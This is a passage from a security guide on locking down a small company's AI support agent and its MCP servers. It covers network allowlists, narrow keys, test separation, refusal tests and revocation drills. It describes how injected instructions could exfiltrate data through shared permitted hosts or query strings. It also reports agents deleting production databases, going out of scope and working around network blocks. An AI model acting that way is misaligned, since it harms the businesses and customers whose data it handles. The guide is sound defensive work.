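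That is strong evidence for an allowlist when the attacker's domain is clearly off the list. The paper itself cautions that attackers who adapt may use other channels, and the most obvious one is a permitted site where a stranger can receive data. The site may rent space to many customers, or it may let anyone submit text. The security company PromptArmor gives several examples in *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026):

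| Entry | Why people add it | How a stranger could receive data there |
|---|---|---|
| `registry.npmjs.org` | To install JavaScript packages | Anyone with a free account can publish a package |
| `github.com` | To download code | Anyone can own a public repository |
| `docs.google.com` | To read shared documents | Anyone can create a form and read the answers |
| `*.amazonaws.com` | To reach one storage folder | Any AWS customer can rent a name that matches |

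Strangers can also use these sites to leave instructions for the agent.

Ready-made lists often include such sites. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* says Codex's cloud version gives the agent no internet access by default but offers a preset of 71 domains for developers, including `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`. AWS's example list for agents contains `.amazonaws.com`, although AWS warns that this allows access to public storage and other endpoints belonging to any of its customers. These lists save time for a coding agent that installs software, but the support agent needs almost nothing on them.

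Even a service that doesn't accept submissions can provide more than the company expects. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes coding tests in which agents fix bugs in old versions of real projects. A public registry for the Go programming language also supplies later versions of those projects, so an agent could download the fixed code. The researchers concluded that the rules have to suit the task as well as the host. An internal service can also provide more than expected if it has its own internet access, as the package service in OpenAI's incident did.

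### Narrowing what a permitted site can do

The easiest fix is to list a more exact hostname. If a motor supplier keeps its manuals in cloud storage, the company can list `motorco-manuals.s3.amazonaws.com` instead of `*.amazonaws.com`. An attacker's storage has a different hostname, so the filter blocks it.

Allowing an exact hostname can't separate one `github.com` customer from another, because they all share that name. The customer's name is in the path, which only a filter that decrypts the request can read. GitHub's firewall accepts entries with a path, such as `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/`, which permits that folder and everything under it but not `/project-2`. OpenShell can also restrict the method and the query string, the part of an address after a question mark. One of NVIDIA's built-in policies permits only GET requests for the list of models and POST requests for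 a chat response at its model service.

GET requests are meant for reading, but an agent limited to them can still send data to a site, because the address can contain text. PromptArmor notes that a Google form can accept answers this way. The support agent's proxy should therefore also restrict the path and refuse query strings.

It can go further by permitting only known pages. Suppose the suppliers have 300 manual pages that the agent might need. If the server accepts only a page number from that list, each request reveals no more than which of the 300 pages the agent chose, or

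log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits

That is about one character of text, and only the supplier's site receives it. A free-form query string of 200 characters could carry a customer's whole address in one request.

If a service identifies customers by account, the filter can restrict requests to the company's own account. AWS lets a company connect to cloud storage through a private endpoint and attach a policy that blocks requests to storage outside its organisation. This works even if an injected instruction supplies an attacker's key, because the policy checks who owns the storage. The policy covers only traffic through that endpoint, so the company also has to keep public storage addresses off its allowlist. A credential broker offers similar protection if it always replaces the key in a request with the company's.

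### Inspecting what leaves

All of these rules concern where a request goes. A filter that decrypts traffic can also search the contents for things that shouldn't leave, such as API keys, card numbers or customers' names. AWS suggests this for companies that need to stop personal data and credentials from leaking. It is one of the few controls that can help when an agent has to send free text to a shared service, such as when a coding agent posts comments on GitHub.

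But pattern matching is easy to defeat. A search for email addresses won't find one that the model has encoded, split across two requests or described in words. Some leaks have no pattern to match, such as order number 4417, which looks like any other four-digit number. Inspection also creates false alarms. If the server makes 1,000 requests a day and the inspector wrongly stops 0.5% of them, someone has to review five a day.

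Decryption also makes the inspecting program as valuable a target as a credential broker, and some connections break when anything decrypts them midway.

The support agent can get much of the benefit without decrypting web traffic. Its gateway already reads the arguments of every tool call, including the requested page, so it could refuse any request that contains the customer's name, email address or postal address. Restricting the tool to page numbers is more reliable than searching for leaks, because it leaves no free text to inspect. Full inspection makes more sense for a company whose agents write to shared services and have access to valuable data.

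### The support agent's list

Suppose the company has three suppliers. Two run their own documentation sites, and the third uses a host that it shares with other businesses. The list for the documentation server could read:

```
default: refuse
program: docs-server

allow GET https://docs.pumps.example/manuals/
allow GET https://help.valves.example/articles/
allow GET https://motorco.filehost.example/public/
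```

Each entry covers one exact hostname and the pages under one path, and the proxy refuses query strings. The pump and valve suppliers control their own sites, so a stranger can't easily receive data there. The company has left out the parts of those sites with search boxes and comment forms. The third entry covers only the motor supplier's path on the shared host, and the company should check that only the supplier can upload files there.

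| Request by the documentation server | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `GET https://docs.pumps.example/manuals/p200` | Allowed | Matches the first entry |
| `GET https://docs.pumps.example/search?text=...` | Refused | Wrong path, and the query could carry data |
| `POST https://help.valves.example/articles/12` | Refused | Submits data |
| `GET https://pumps.example/` | Refused | The list has only the `docs` subdomain |
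| `GET https://other.filehost.example/public/` | Refused | Belongs to another customer of the shared host |
| A redirect to `cdn.valves.example` | Refused | Not listed; someone can review and add it |
| `GET https://203.0.113.10/manuals/p200` | Refused | Bare IP address, even though it may be the supplier's |
| `GET http://169.254.169.254/` | Refused | Could return the machine's credentials |
| `GET https://api.github.com/` | Refused | Only the issue server needs the code host |

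The last refusal depends on giving each program its own list. If all three servers shared one list, the documentation server could contact the code host, and the issue server could contact the suppliers. OpenShell enforces this separation within one sandbox. Its proxy allows a connection only if the destination and the requesting program match the same rule, according to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*.

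Such rules can be too broad because they identify a program by the location of its file. One of NVIDIA's examples gives access to `/usr/bin/node`, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, so any script it runs would get the same access. If the company's MCP servers are all written in JavaScript, separate containers would keep them apart more reliably. The issue server's container could then reach only the code host, and the order server's only the database.

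The company will probably miss a few necessary addresses at first. OpenShell and the system in *Avalon-M1* can both log requests that a rule would refuse, without blocking them. A few days in this mode will show which addresses the agent needs, but the rule doesn't protect the server in the meantime. A person should review each logged address before adding it, because an injected instruction may have caused the request. When the rules become stricter, open connections also have to close, or a program could keep using one that the new rules forbid. *Avalon-M1* closes them when it switches a sandbox from setup to the agent's own policy.

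The allowlist doesn't make the permitted pages trustworthy. If someone breaks into the valve supplier's site and adds instructions to an article, the documentation server will still fetch the article, and the model may follow the instructions. The allowlist makes it harder to send data to the attacker through this server, but the agent's other tools still need their own limits.

### How long the list should be

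A short allowlist can stop the agent from finishing its work. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues measured this for coding agents in *Permission Denied* (2026). They ran 12 combinations of a model and its harness on 89 tasks, with a fixed list of 205 domains in the strictest setting. The standard solutions to 36 of the tasks needed the network and used 30 domains between them. Only 9 of those domains were on the list, and the researchers deliberately didn't add the other 21.

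The allowlist alone made only one task impossible. For the others, the agents could get an equivalent file from a permitted site, such as the same statistics packages from a different registry. This suggests that an allowlist can leave out many useful domains without making much work impossible.

But finding another way took effort. Runs in which agents hit the network limits averaged 10.5 refusals, compared with 1.4 in runs where they hit privilege limits. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. That drop also reflects limits on files and privileges, so it isn't clear how much the network list contributed. In two tasks that the researchers studied closely, the strict setting roughly tripled the median cost of a run, almost entirely because agents built workarounds.

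The agents hadn't been told about the restrictions, and a blocked site returned only a "403" error. A clearer message might save some wasted effort. Claude Code gives the model the name of the blocked host, and GitHub adds a warning to the agent's pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. Clear messages also help the company find the cause, since AWS notes that a 403 may instead come from a website that blocks automated visitors.

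The risk of adding domains to an allowlist depends more on which domains they are than on how many. Adding 20 suppliers' own sites exposes the support agent to mistakes by 20 more companies, but adding `*.amazonaws.com` lets any AWS customer receive the agent's data. The company can therefore be fairly generous with sites that only a supplier controls and strict with shared ones.

The company can also count how many tickets the agent couldn't handle with a short list. Suppose 60 of the 200 recorded tickets need a supplier's page, and the three listed suppliers cover 57 of those. The agent would have to pass the other 3 to an employee. If those 3 need pages from a shared host with no narrower address, having an employee answer them is probably better than letting the agent reach the whole host on all 200 tickets.

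## What goes wrong most often in small deployments?

Nobody seems to have published a count of agent failures at small companies. Researchers and security vendors have counted related things, such as the keys that open-source MCP servers use, the servers anyone can reach over the internet, and public reports of agents causing damage. These counts show which mistakes are common in general, but each sample is biased.

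### Static keys in open-source servers

Figures on MCP credentials often come from one October 2025 study, *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, written for the security company Astrix (Skverer, 2025). It reported that 88% of open-source MCP servers require credentials, and that 53% rely on static API keys or access tokens while only 8.5% use OAuth.

Astrix collected the README files from 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model classify them. It didn't run the servers or read their code. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the percentages are presumably based on about 3,600 servers. The sample also over-represents popular projects, because GitHub's search returns only 1,000 results per query and Astrix sorted them by popularity.

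The model couldn't identify the type of credential for another 26.4% of servers. If it classified the rest correctly, between 53% and about 79% of all servers use static keys, and between 8.5% and about 35% use OAuth. Most servers would therefore use static keys even if all the unidentified ones used OAuth.

A static key isn't necessarily dangerous. The support agent's order server would count towards the 53% because it uses a database password, even though that password gives access to only four columns. Astrix also had a reason to stress the danger, since the same post announced its tool for fetching keys from a vault.

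Later writers have repeated the numbers without mentioning these limits. *Agent Authenticator* cited them in November 2026 as results for 5,205 servers. Waxell's *Your MCP Agents Are Over-Privileged. Here's How to Fix It* cites the study and adds that servers with authentication almost always use a single broad token. Astrix didn't report how broad the tokens were.

Surveys also suggest that static keys are common. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 44% of organisations used or planned to use static API keys for agents. An opinion piece in SC Media describes another survey, in which 67% of organisations relied heavily on static credentials. These organisations had an incident rate 20 percentage points higher than those with low reliance. Static credentials may be part of the reason, but organisations that rely on them may also have older systems and weaker security.

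### Servers open to the internet

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live remote servers through two search engines for internet-connected machines. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools to anyone, 30.45% authenticated clients with OAuth and 29% used static keys.

The OAuth share is more than three times Astrix's, but the two studies measured different credentials. Astrix looked mainly at the credential a server uses to access the service behind it, while Zhou and colleagues looked at the credential a client presents to the server.

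Many open servers are probably harmless. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection and found that most were tests or demonstrations. But one server, meant for internal use, had no authentication, so anyone who could connect could query over 5,000 of a company's customer records, with names, phone numbers and addresses. The researchers reported the problem and obtained a public vulnerability number for it.

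They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. About 115 had a flaw in how they automatically registered new clients. The researchers chose only servers with automatic registration, so the result is less relevant to a company that registers its one or two clients by hand.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 servers tested in July 2026 lacked OAuth, compared with 69.55% in the larger study. Not all the servers without OAuth were open, because some used static keys. Padilla found servers through different sources, including software registries, and open servers are presumably easier to test.

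Three days after Padilla confirmed 464 servers in one scan, 41.6% of them had disappeared. Padilla compares this to the pace of a weekend project and infers that developers skip security reviews. The disappearances fit the idea that many servers are short-lived experiments, but they don't show whether anyone reviewed the servers' security.

The number of exposed servers is also uncertain. Goldberg's *Mapping MCP Servers Study*, an early count, found 1,862. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) gives 12,520 for 28 April and over 21,000 for 6 May. Censys started collecting this data only on 24 April, so much of the rise probably came from its scanner finding servers that already existed. It counted 1,056 services that offered database queries, but it only read their lists of tools and didn't run any. It also warns that some servers may be decoys set up to attract attackers.

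For *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, went further and called some of the tools. About 42% of the exposed servers returned real data to an anonymous caller, and about 10% gave access to a sensitive system. Some belonged to Fortune 500 companies, so this mistake isn't limited to small teams.

Wiz describes a common habit in which a developer stores the backend's key on the server, puts the server on a cloud address that anyone can reach, and never adds a login. This is a more convincing cause of exposed servers than old software, which Wiz also partly blames. Wiz found that nearly all the exposed servers used the original 2024 version of the protocol, which had no authentication rules, but Censys found 89.4% of services on the March 2025 version. Client and server agree on a version when they connect, so each result may partly reflect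 which version the scanner requested.

### Leaked keys

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked keys, searched public GitHub repositories for them. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 still worked. It doesn't give the number of configuration files without secrets, so the share of MCP users who leak keys is unknown.

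Keys leak partly because popular setup guides tell users to put them directly into these files. A developer who follows one and then publishes the project also publishes the key. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) reports that 14% of the leaked secrets were PostgreSQL connection strings, which usually contain a database password. If that share also applies to the working secrets, about 300 of them gave access to a database.

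Many leaked keys stay valid for years. GitGuardian retested leaked keys that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. It also reports that internal repositories are about six times more likely than public ones to contain keys, and that about 28% of leaks start outside repositories, in places such as Slack.

Similar problems occur in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 17,022 skills and found credential problems in 520 of them, or 3.1%. Developers' negligence accounted for 84% of the cases, and the most common mistake was leaving in test code that prints a key. Agent software often copies printed output into the model's context, where the model can repeat the key.

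### Damage without an attacker

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) describe an attempt by the security company Cyera to count the harm that agents cause. Cyera gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. Its sources included incident databases, safety research, the security press and online discussions of software failures. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the records, and Cyera's researchers reviewed the results and kept 344 cases. They say that in 188 of these, an AI system directly harmed an organisation without an outside attacker.

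They also give a breakdown by type of harm:

| Type of case | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 | 30% |
| Poor access control or bypassed safeguards | 59 | 27% |
| Disrupted services or machines | 30 | 14% |
| False or silently corrupted records | 23 | 11% |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 | 10% |
| Lost or wasted money | 19 | 9% |

The cases add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. They also describe the 188 once as cases without an attacker and once as cases that involved production systems. The shares above are based on the total of 218 and are only a rough guide.

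Deletions make up the largest group of incidents, and coding agents caused most of them. The three-person company should therefore worry about the coding agents on its owners' computers as well as the support agent.

The collection is also very broad, including self-driving taxis that stopped in traffic and a company that left a chatbot's customer records open to the public. Some cases appear to rest on one user's complaint on GitHub. The entry for PocketOS says the company permanently lost some data, although its hosting company had restored it about a month earlier. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also says the agent deleted all the backups. Cyera used OECD records as a source, so early errors like this can spread into later counts.

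Cyera found 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. It links the rise to the spread of coding agents. That is plausible, but wider use would produce more cases even if each agent were no more dangerous than before.

Other collections give very different totals. According to Channel Dive, the software company StackGen searched almost 180,000 public records and found at least nine cases since 2025 in which agents destroyed data or systems. TECH+'s *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) describes an Orca archive of 354 security incidents up to 22 September 2026, of which 127 caused confirmed damage. Orca's archive includes attacks, which Cyera's 188 cases leave out.

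Cyera benefits if companies see agents as dangerous. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* (2026) uses the same theme to promote a product called Agent Guardian. This gives Cyera a reason to include borderline cases in its count, though it doesn't make the cases false.

### The deleted television series

Such stories are hard to check, including a widely reported case from October 2026. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the edited second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show. The production company, Mastiff, had reportedly given the agent access to its server, and nobody could restore the files. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) repeats Aftonbladet's estimate that the deletion destroyed hundreds of days of work.

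The show was due to start on 22 November, about five weeks later. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that it had to postpone the premiere until 2027 so that editors could cut the season again. The raw footage had survived.

But *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion, with no AI involved. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said that a backup had failed.

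In *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, Gil (2026) attributes the claim that an agent deleted the season to unnamed sources. TV4 may want to protect its reputation or its producer's, but a named director publicly gave its account after an investigation. On this evidence, the case shouldn't count as damage by an agent.

Some outlets blamed AI before the cause was established. Euronews described the AI claim as disputed on the first day, but Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, stated as fact that an agent had deleted the season and gave TV4's explanation only below the headline. Someone collecting incidents from the press could easily list this one as an agent failure.

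The same precautions would have helped whether an agent or a person deleted the files. Editors need to save new versions, but few people or programs need permission to delete a finished season. A trial restore before the deletion could also have revealed that the backup didn't work.

### Harmless deployments and unreported losses

None of these collections counts the agents that caused no harm. To estimate the risk for one deployment, a researcher would need to know how many deployments there are and what share of harmful cases becomes public:

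risk = C / (p × N)

Here C is the number of known cases, p is the share of cases that become public and N is the number of deployments. Nobody knows p or N. With Cyera's 188 cases, some invented values give these results:

| | 100,000 deployments | 10 million deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Every case becomes public | 0.19% | 0.002% |
| 1 case in 100 becomes public | 19% | 0.19% |

The highest result is 10,000 times the lowest, so the 188 cases give almost no information about how likely a particular company is to suffer harm.

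Many incidents probably go unreported. In *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, Mascellino (2026) reports a survey in which nearly two thirds of companies had seen an agent go beyond its intended task, though some of those events may have been trivial. Halamish and Tokarev also expect many leaks and permission problems to stay private, partly because companies don't notice them. Even Anthropic found its evaluation incidents only by searching old records.

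Problems at small companies may be especially hard to count. An internet scan can't find a server that runs only on an employee's laptop, and the press is less likely to cover a lost database at a three-person company. But individual developers often describe their accidents online, including the one whose database Opus 5 erased. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

### Ten failure patterns

This table is in no particular order because the counts are too rough to rank mistakes by frequency. The patterns come from the cases and measurements above and from the weaknesses described in earlier sections.

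| Pattern | Usual cause | Visible sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, agents and tests share one key | The key already worked, so everyone copied it | The log shows one account for all of them | Create a key for each agent, server and test, then revoke the old one |
| An agent uses an employee's personal token | The token was at hand during setup | The agent's issues appear under the employee's name | Give the agent its own identity and access to one repository |
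| A key permits far more than the tool needs | Nobody knew what the agent would need | The log shows no use of most permissions | Remove the unused permissions and rerun the recorded tickets |
| Tests use production by default | The code falls back to the live address if a setting is missing | Test records appear among real orders | Remove the default so that the test stops with an error |
| A temporary wildcard stays on the allowlist | Someone added it to fix an urgent problem | An entry begins with `*` and nobody remembers why | List exact names and give every exception an end date |
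| An update adds tools | The policy permits everything on the server | The list of tools is longer than the approved one | Permit tools by full name and fix the server's version |
| The network list covers the shell but not the servers | The sandbox contains only shell commands | An MCP server can reach a site that the shell can't | Put each server behind its own network list |
| A configuration file with a key enters a repository | A setup guide put the key in the file | A scanner finds the key in the repository's history | Revoke the key, then store its replacement elsewhere |
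| A test server stays open to the internet | Someone skipped the login for a quick trial | An outside computer can list its tools without a credential | Shut it down or require a credential |
| Nobody knows which keys exist | Different people created them over several years | Nobody dares to revoke an old key | List each key's owner, purpose and location, then disable any key without an owner |

*Agent Authenticator* finds similar problems in five incidents that involved coding agents or developers' credentials: keys that the agent can read, safeguards that run inside the agent, permissions that are too broad, and logs that can't distinguish an agent from a person. The second problem isn't in the table, but it is the reason to put a gateway outside the agent.

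Production defaults are easy to miss because the mistake can be a single line of code:

```python
db_url = os.environ.get("ORDERS_DB", PRODUCTION_DB)
```

This line reads the database address from a setting called `ORDERS_DB` and uses the production address if the setting is missing. A developer may have written it to keep the live service running after a configuration mistake. If the company moves its nightly test to a new machine and forgets the setting, the test will connect to production without any error. The safer version has no default:

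```python
db_url = os.environ["ORDERS_DB"]
```

The program now stops if the setting is missing. Someone will have to fix the test in the morning, but the test won't affect a customer's order.

A company that accidentally publishes a key in a repository has to revoke it, even if it was public for only a few minutes. Deleting the key from the file is not enough, because the repository's history keeps the old version and other people may already have copied the key.

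### Why small teams fall into them

Overly broad permissions are easy to miss because they usually cause no error, while overly narrow ones cause an error straight away. Suppose a supplier moves its manuals and the support agent can't fetch them. An employee adds `*.filehost.example` to the allowlist and the agent works again, so nothing prompts anyone to remove the wildcard later. Waxell describes the same pattern with keys, where teams choose full access to get an agent running, plan to narrow it later and never do.

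A larger company can have one person request access and another approve it. In a three-person company, the employee who sets up the agent may also create its keys, review its permissions and repair it when it fails at night. That person has a strong reason to choose broad permissions, which are less likely to make the agent fail. Narrowing a key also takes time that could go to customers, and it produces no visible change when it succeeds.

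Setting permissions for a few servers takes fairly little time. In the AgentBound study, two people needed about 20 minutes per server to write a list of permissions by hand. At that rate, the support agent's three servers would take an hour. Testing the result and finding the right settings at each provider could take several more hours. The work also recurs whenever a server adds a tool the company wants to use.

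Even a small company can lose track of its credentials. The support agent has a token for issues, a database password, and two keys for the AI provider, one for production and one for tests. If each of the three owners also runs a coding agent with a code-host token, a database login and an AI key, that adds nine more, for a total of 13. If one owner leaves, someone has to know which of the 13 that person created or could read.

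Larger organisations have this problem too. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, only 21% kept a real-time list of their agents, and 8% had no list. A small company doesn't need special software to track its keys, since 13 keys fit in a spreadsheet. The list should contain the name and location of each key but never the key itself.

A separate copy of production for tests can be inexpensive, although cost is the usual argument against it. Suppose the company pays $60 a month for its order database. A second server of the same size running all the time would double the bill. But if the nightly test needs only one hour, the provider charges by the hour, and the company switches the test server off afterwards, the extra cost is about $60 / 24 = $2.50 a month, plus a little for storage. The made-up orders for 200 tickets also fit on a much smaller machine than the real database needs.

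The larger burden is keeping the test copy of the order database similar to production. Every time someone changes the structure of the live database, the test copy has to change too, and a company in a hurry may skip that step. The tests then start failing for reasons unrelated to the agent, and pointing them at the live database looks like an easy fix.

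## How can a small team set up these limits and test that they hold?

The company can set up most of the support agent's limits in about two working days, because much of the work is changing settings in services it already uses. It first lists what each server should be able to reach, then compares that list with the keys now in use to see which keys to replace.

### The access table

The table has one row for each server in each environment. The three production servers run in separate containers on one machine, and the evaluation servers run on another. The agent connects to each server over HTTP with a separate access token. Ana, Ben and Mei are the company's three owners.

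| Server and environment | Tools | Key | Scope | Expiry | Permitted domains | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues, production | `search_issues`, `open_issue` | GitHub App token | Issues in one private repository | 1 hour | `api.github.com` | Ana |
| Issues, evaluation | The same two | None | A file for each run | None | None | Ana |
| Orders, production | `get_order` | Password for `support_agent` | Four columns, one customer at a time | 90 days | `orders-db.internal` | Ben |
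| Orders, evaluation | `get_order` | A new password for each ticket | The same columns, with made-up orders | 6 a.m. that morning | `eval-db.internal` | Ben |
| Documentation, production | `get_manual` | None | 300 numbered pages | None | `docs.pumps.example`, `help.valves.example`, `motorco.filehost.example` | Mei |
| Documentation, evaluation | `get_manual` | None | Saved copies of the same pages | None | None | Mei |

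Keys that don't belong to a server need their own rows. These include the GitHub App's private key, the agent's access tokens, the two AI provider keys and the keys that the owners' coding agents use. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also includes SSH keys and signed-in sessions when considering the damage an agent could do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

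The owner of a row stores the key and replaces it before it expires. One of the other two people approves any change, and all three can shut the agent down. An NCSC blog post that New Business reprinted advises deciding, before connecting an agent to real systems, who owns it, who approves its access and who can stop it.

The table will go out of date unless someone checks it. Once a month, each owner can list the keys that exist at each service and compare them with the table. In PostgreSQL, this query lists every role that can log in:

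```sql
SELECT rolname, rolvaliduntil
  FROM pg_roles
 WHERE rolcanlogin;
```

If nobody can explain a role, Ben can disable it with `ALTER ROLE ... NOLOGIN` and see whether anything breaks. Unlike deleting the role, this takes seconds to undo.

### What to do first

The times below are rough estimates for someone who knows the systems.

| Step | Time | New software |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replace broad keys | 2 hours | None |
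| 2. Separate evaluation from production | 15 minutes to remove production keys, then a day | A stand-in issue server, which the company writes |
| 3. Make database access read-only | 1 hour | None |
| 4. Restrict the network | Half a day | A free filtering proxy, or none if the cloud provider's firewall can do it |
| 5. Add a gateway, if needed | A day, plus upkeep | A gateway |

Replacing broad keys is the first step because a narrow key's limits, unlike a gateway's, apply wherever someone uses the key. The original code-host key covers 30 repositories and allows 360 combinations of operation and repository. Replacing it with a key for one repository removes at least 348 of them.

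Separating evaluation from production comes second because most of the agent's runs are tests, which nobody watches. If customers send 40 tickets a day, tests make up 200 of the 240 daily runs. Deleting the production keys from the test machine takes minutes and prevents most of the possible harm. The tests won't work until the company has built the stand-in and the test database, but it can do without test scores for a few nights.

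The read-only database role takes less time to set up than a test database. If the order server's current login can change or delete orders, Ben should replace it with that role as soon as the production keys are off the test machine, and build the test database afterwards.

Network limits come fourth because they mainly prevent leaks, and Cyera's rough count of incidents includes far more deletions than exposures. They also take longer to set up correctly, since the company has to find out which addresses each server needs. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) suggests an outgoing proxy, such as Squid or tinyproxy, that permits specific addresses and methods. A proxy that checks only hostnames is enough to start with, because the documentation server accepts only page numbers.

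Whether the company needs a gateway depends on whose servers it uses. If Ana writes a small issue server that offers only two of the agent's four tools and always uses the same repository, there are no other tools to hide. The order server can take the customer's number from the ticketing system. But if the company uses GitHub's own server, it needs a way to filter the dozens of tools that server offers. A gateway also becomes more useful when several agents share the same servers. The NSA warns that security proxies designed for MCP are still maturing and calls for caution when they handle sensitive data, which is another reason to set the other limits first.

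### Why a configured limit may not work

A setting may not have the effect someone intended. The row-level security policy for orders was valid SQL, but it had no effect while the view ran with its owner's permissions. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had an open internet connection for about three months, even though the prompt described a closed environment.

Suppose one limit in ten has a mistake of this kind. A normal night's work doesn't change that estimate, because the agent's permitted calls succeed whether or not the limit works. Now suppose a test attempts a forbidden call, and that such a test would reveal 95% of these mistakes. If the service refuses the call, the chance that the limit is faulty falls from 10% to

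(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.6%

### Calls that must fail

The company needs at least one refusal test for each kind of limit. Each test pairs a forbidden call with a similar one that must succeed:

| Forbidden call | Expected error | Call that must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| As `support_agent`, change the status of order −1 | PostgreSQL error 42501, permission denied | Read the dummy customer's order |
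| Log in to the production database with an evaluation password | PostgreSQL error 28P01, password authentication failed | Log in to the test database with it |
| Connect to the production database from the test machine | Timeout or connection refused | Connect from the production machine |
| Look up `example.com` from the documentation server | Refusal by the resolver, or a 403 from the proxy | Fetch a page from a listed supplier |
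| Call the hidden tool `list_branches` on the issue server | MCP error −32602, unknown tool | Call `search_issues` |
| Send the documentation server's token to the order server | HTTP 401 | Send it to the documentation server |

Each forbidden call is harmless even if the limit is missing. No order has the number −1, so a successful update would change nothing. The update still tests the limit because PostgreSQL checks permissions before it looks for matching rows. Listing branches only reads data. Testing with a real deletion would be reckless because the limit might not work.

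The second and third tests check the key and the network separately. The password test has to run from a machine that can reach production, because the network would block an attempt from the test machine and the company wouldn't learn whether the production database accepts the evaluation password.

A call can also fail for the wrong reason. The database update might fail because the test didn't set a customer number, and an expired token gets a 401 from any server. A name ending in `.invalid` would fail to resolve even without an allowlist, while `example.com` exists and would resolve. The test script should therefore make the permitted call first and then check for the exact error:

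```python
def must_refuse(name, permitted, forbidden, expected):
    permitted()
    try:
        forbidden()
    except Refused as error:
        if error.code not in expected:
            raise SystemExit(f"{name}: wrong error, {error.code}")
    else:
        raise SystemExit(f"{name}: call went through")
```

`Refused` is an exception the script raises for any error from a service, and `expected` is the list of acceptable codes. The script sends the calls itself because the model might decline to make them, which would leave the limit untested.

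The script should run after every configuration change, including a new server version or an edit to the proxy's list. It takes seconds, so the company can also run it before each nightly evaluation, in case someone changed a setting at a provider without telling the others. If a test fails, the agent should stay off until someone finds the cause.

These tests cover single calls, but an agent can also do harm through many permitted calls. Surapani and colleagues name limits on such accumulated access as one of two main gaps in current systems. The company can at least test a simple limit on the number of calls. If the order server allows 60 lookups an hour, the script can make 61 within an hour on the test machine and check that the server refuses the last one.

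### A decoy key

A decoy key can help a team detect that someone has found a key, which refusal tests don't reveal. The decoy looks like a real key but grants no access, and no program has a reason to use it, so any attempt to use it deserves attention.

For example, the company could create an AWS user with no permissions and put its access key in a file called `old-deploy.env` on each owner's computer. AWS logs attempts to use the key, and a rule can send a message to all three owners. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found in an unrelated file. A decoy in a similar place could have warned PocketOS, but only if the agent had tried it before the real token.

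If a computer has three real keys and one decoy, an intruder who tries one key at random has a 1 in 4 chance of setting off the alarm, and one who tries two has a 1 in 2 chance. An intruder who recognises the useful keys may never touch the decoy, and an injected instruction that works through the MCP servers doesn't need a key. The decoy is still worthwhile because it takes little effort to set up.

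The decoy should be listed in the access table, or an owner may delete it or "fix" it by giving it permissions. Once a month, someone should use it on purpose and measure how long the message takes to arrive. NIST, NSA and CISA similarly include validating monitors among their ten practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents.

### A drill for revoking a key

Every three months, one owner picks a key at random and a different owner replaces it as if it had leaked. The first drill should use an evaluation key so that mistakes don't affect customers. The steps are:

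1. Start a timer, and use the access table to find where the key is and which programs use it.
2. Revoke the key. For a database password, change it and close the role's open connections.
3. Try the old key and check that the service refuses it. Note the time.
4. Create a new key, give it to the server and run the refusal tests.
5. Send a ticket from the dummy customer and check the answer. Note the time again.
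6. Correct any mistakes in the access table.

The first time shows how long a thief could have kept using the key, and the second shows how long employees would have to answer order questions themselves.

The company also needs a way to stop the agent when nobody knows what has gone wrong. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC advises organisations to make sure they can halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model. Revoking the production key for the AI provider would stop the support agent, and new tickets would wait for a person. Revoking that key wouldn't stop a thief who already had the database password, so the owners would have to replace the other credentials next.

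The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence assistants agents* has a plan short enough for a small team: contain the problem, replace tokens, review access and communicate. Google Cloud also recommends preparing a data recovery strategy. Ben can test one during the drill by restoring last night's backup to a temporary server, checking the number of orders and deleting the copy.

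### When a task fails for lack of access

Narrow permissions will sometimes block a legitimate task. An employee with a customer waiting may then add a wildcard or borrow a broader key, so the company should agree on a procedure in advance:

1. The agent passes the ticket to an employee, who finishes it by hand without changing any limits.
2. The employee records the refused call and decides whether the task really required it. The agent's own explanation doesn't count.
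3. If the need keeps coming up, the owner of that row proposes the smallest change that would meet it, with an end date.
4. Another owner approves the change, and they try it in the evaluation environment.
5. They add a refusal test for something close to the new permission and run all the tests before and after the change goes live.
6. On the end date, the owner removes the permission unless the log shows that the agent still uses it.

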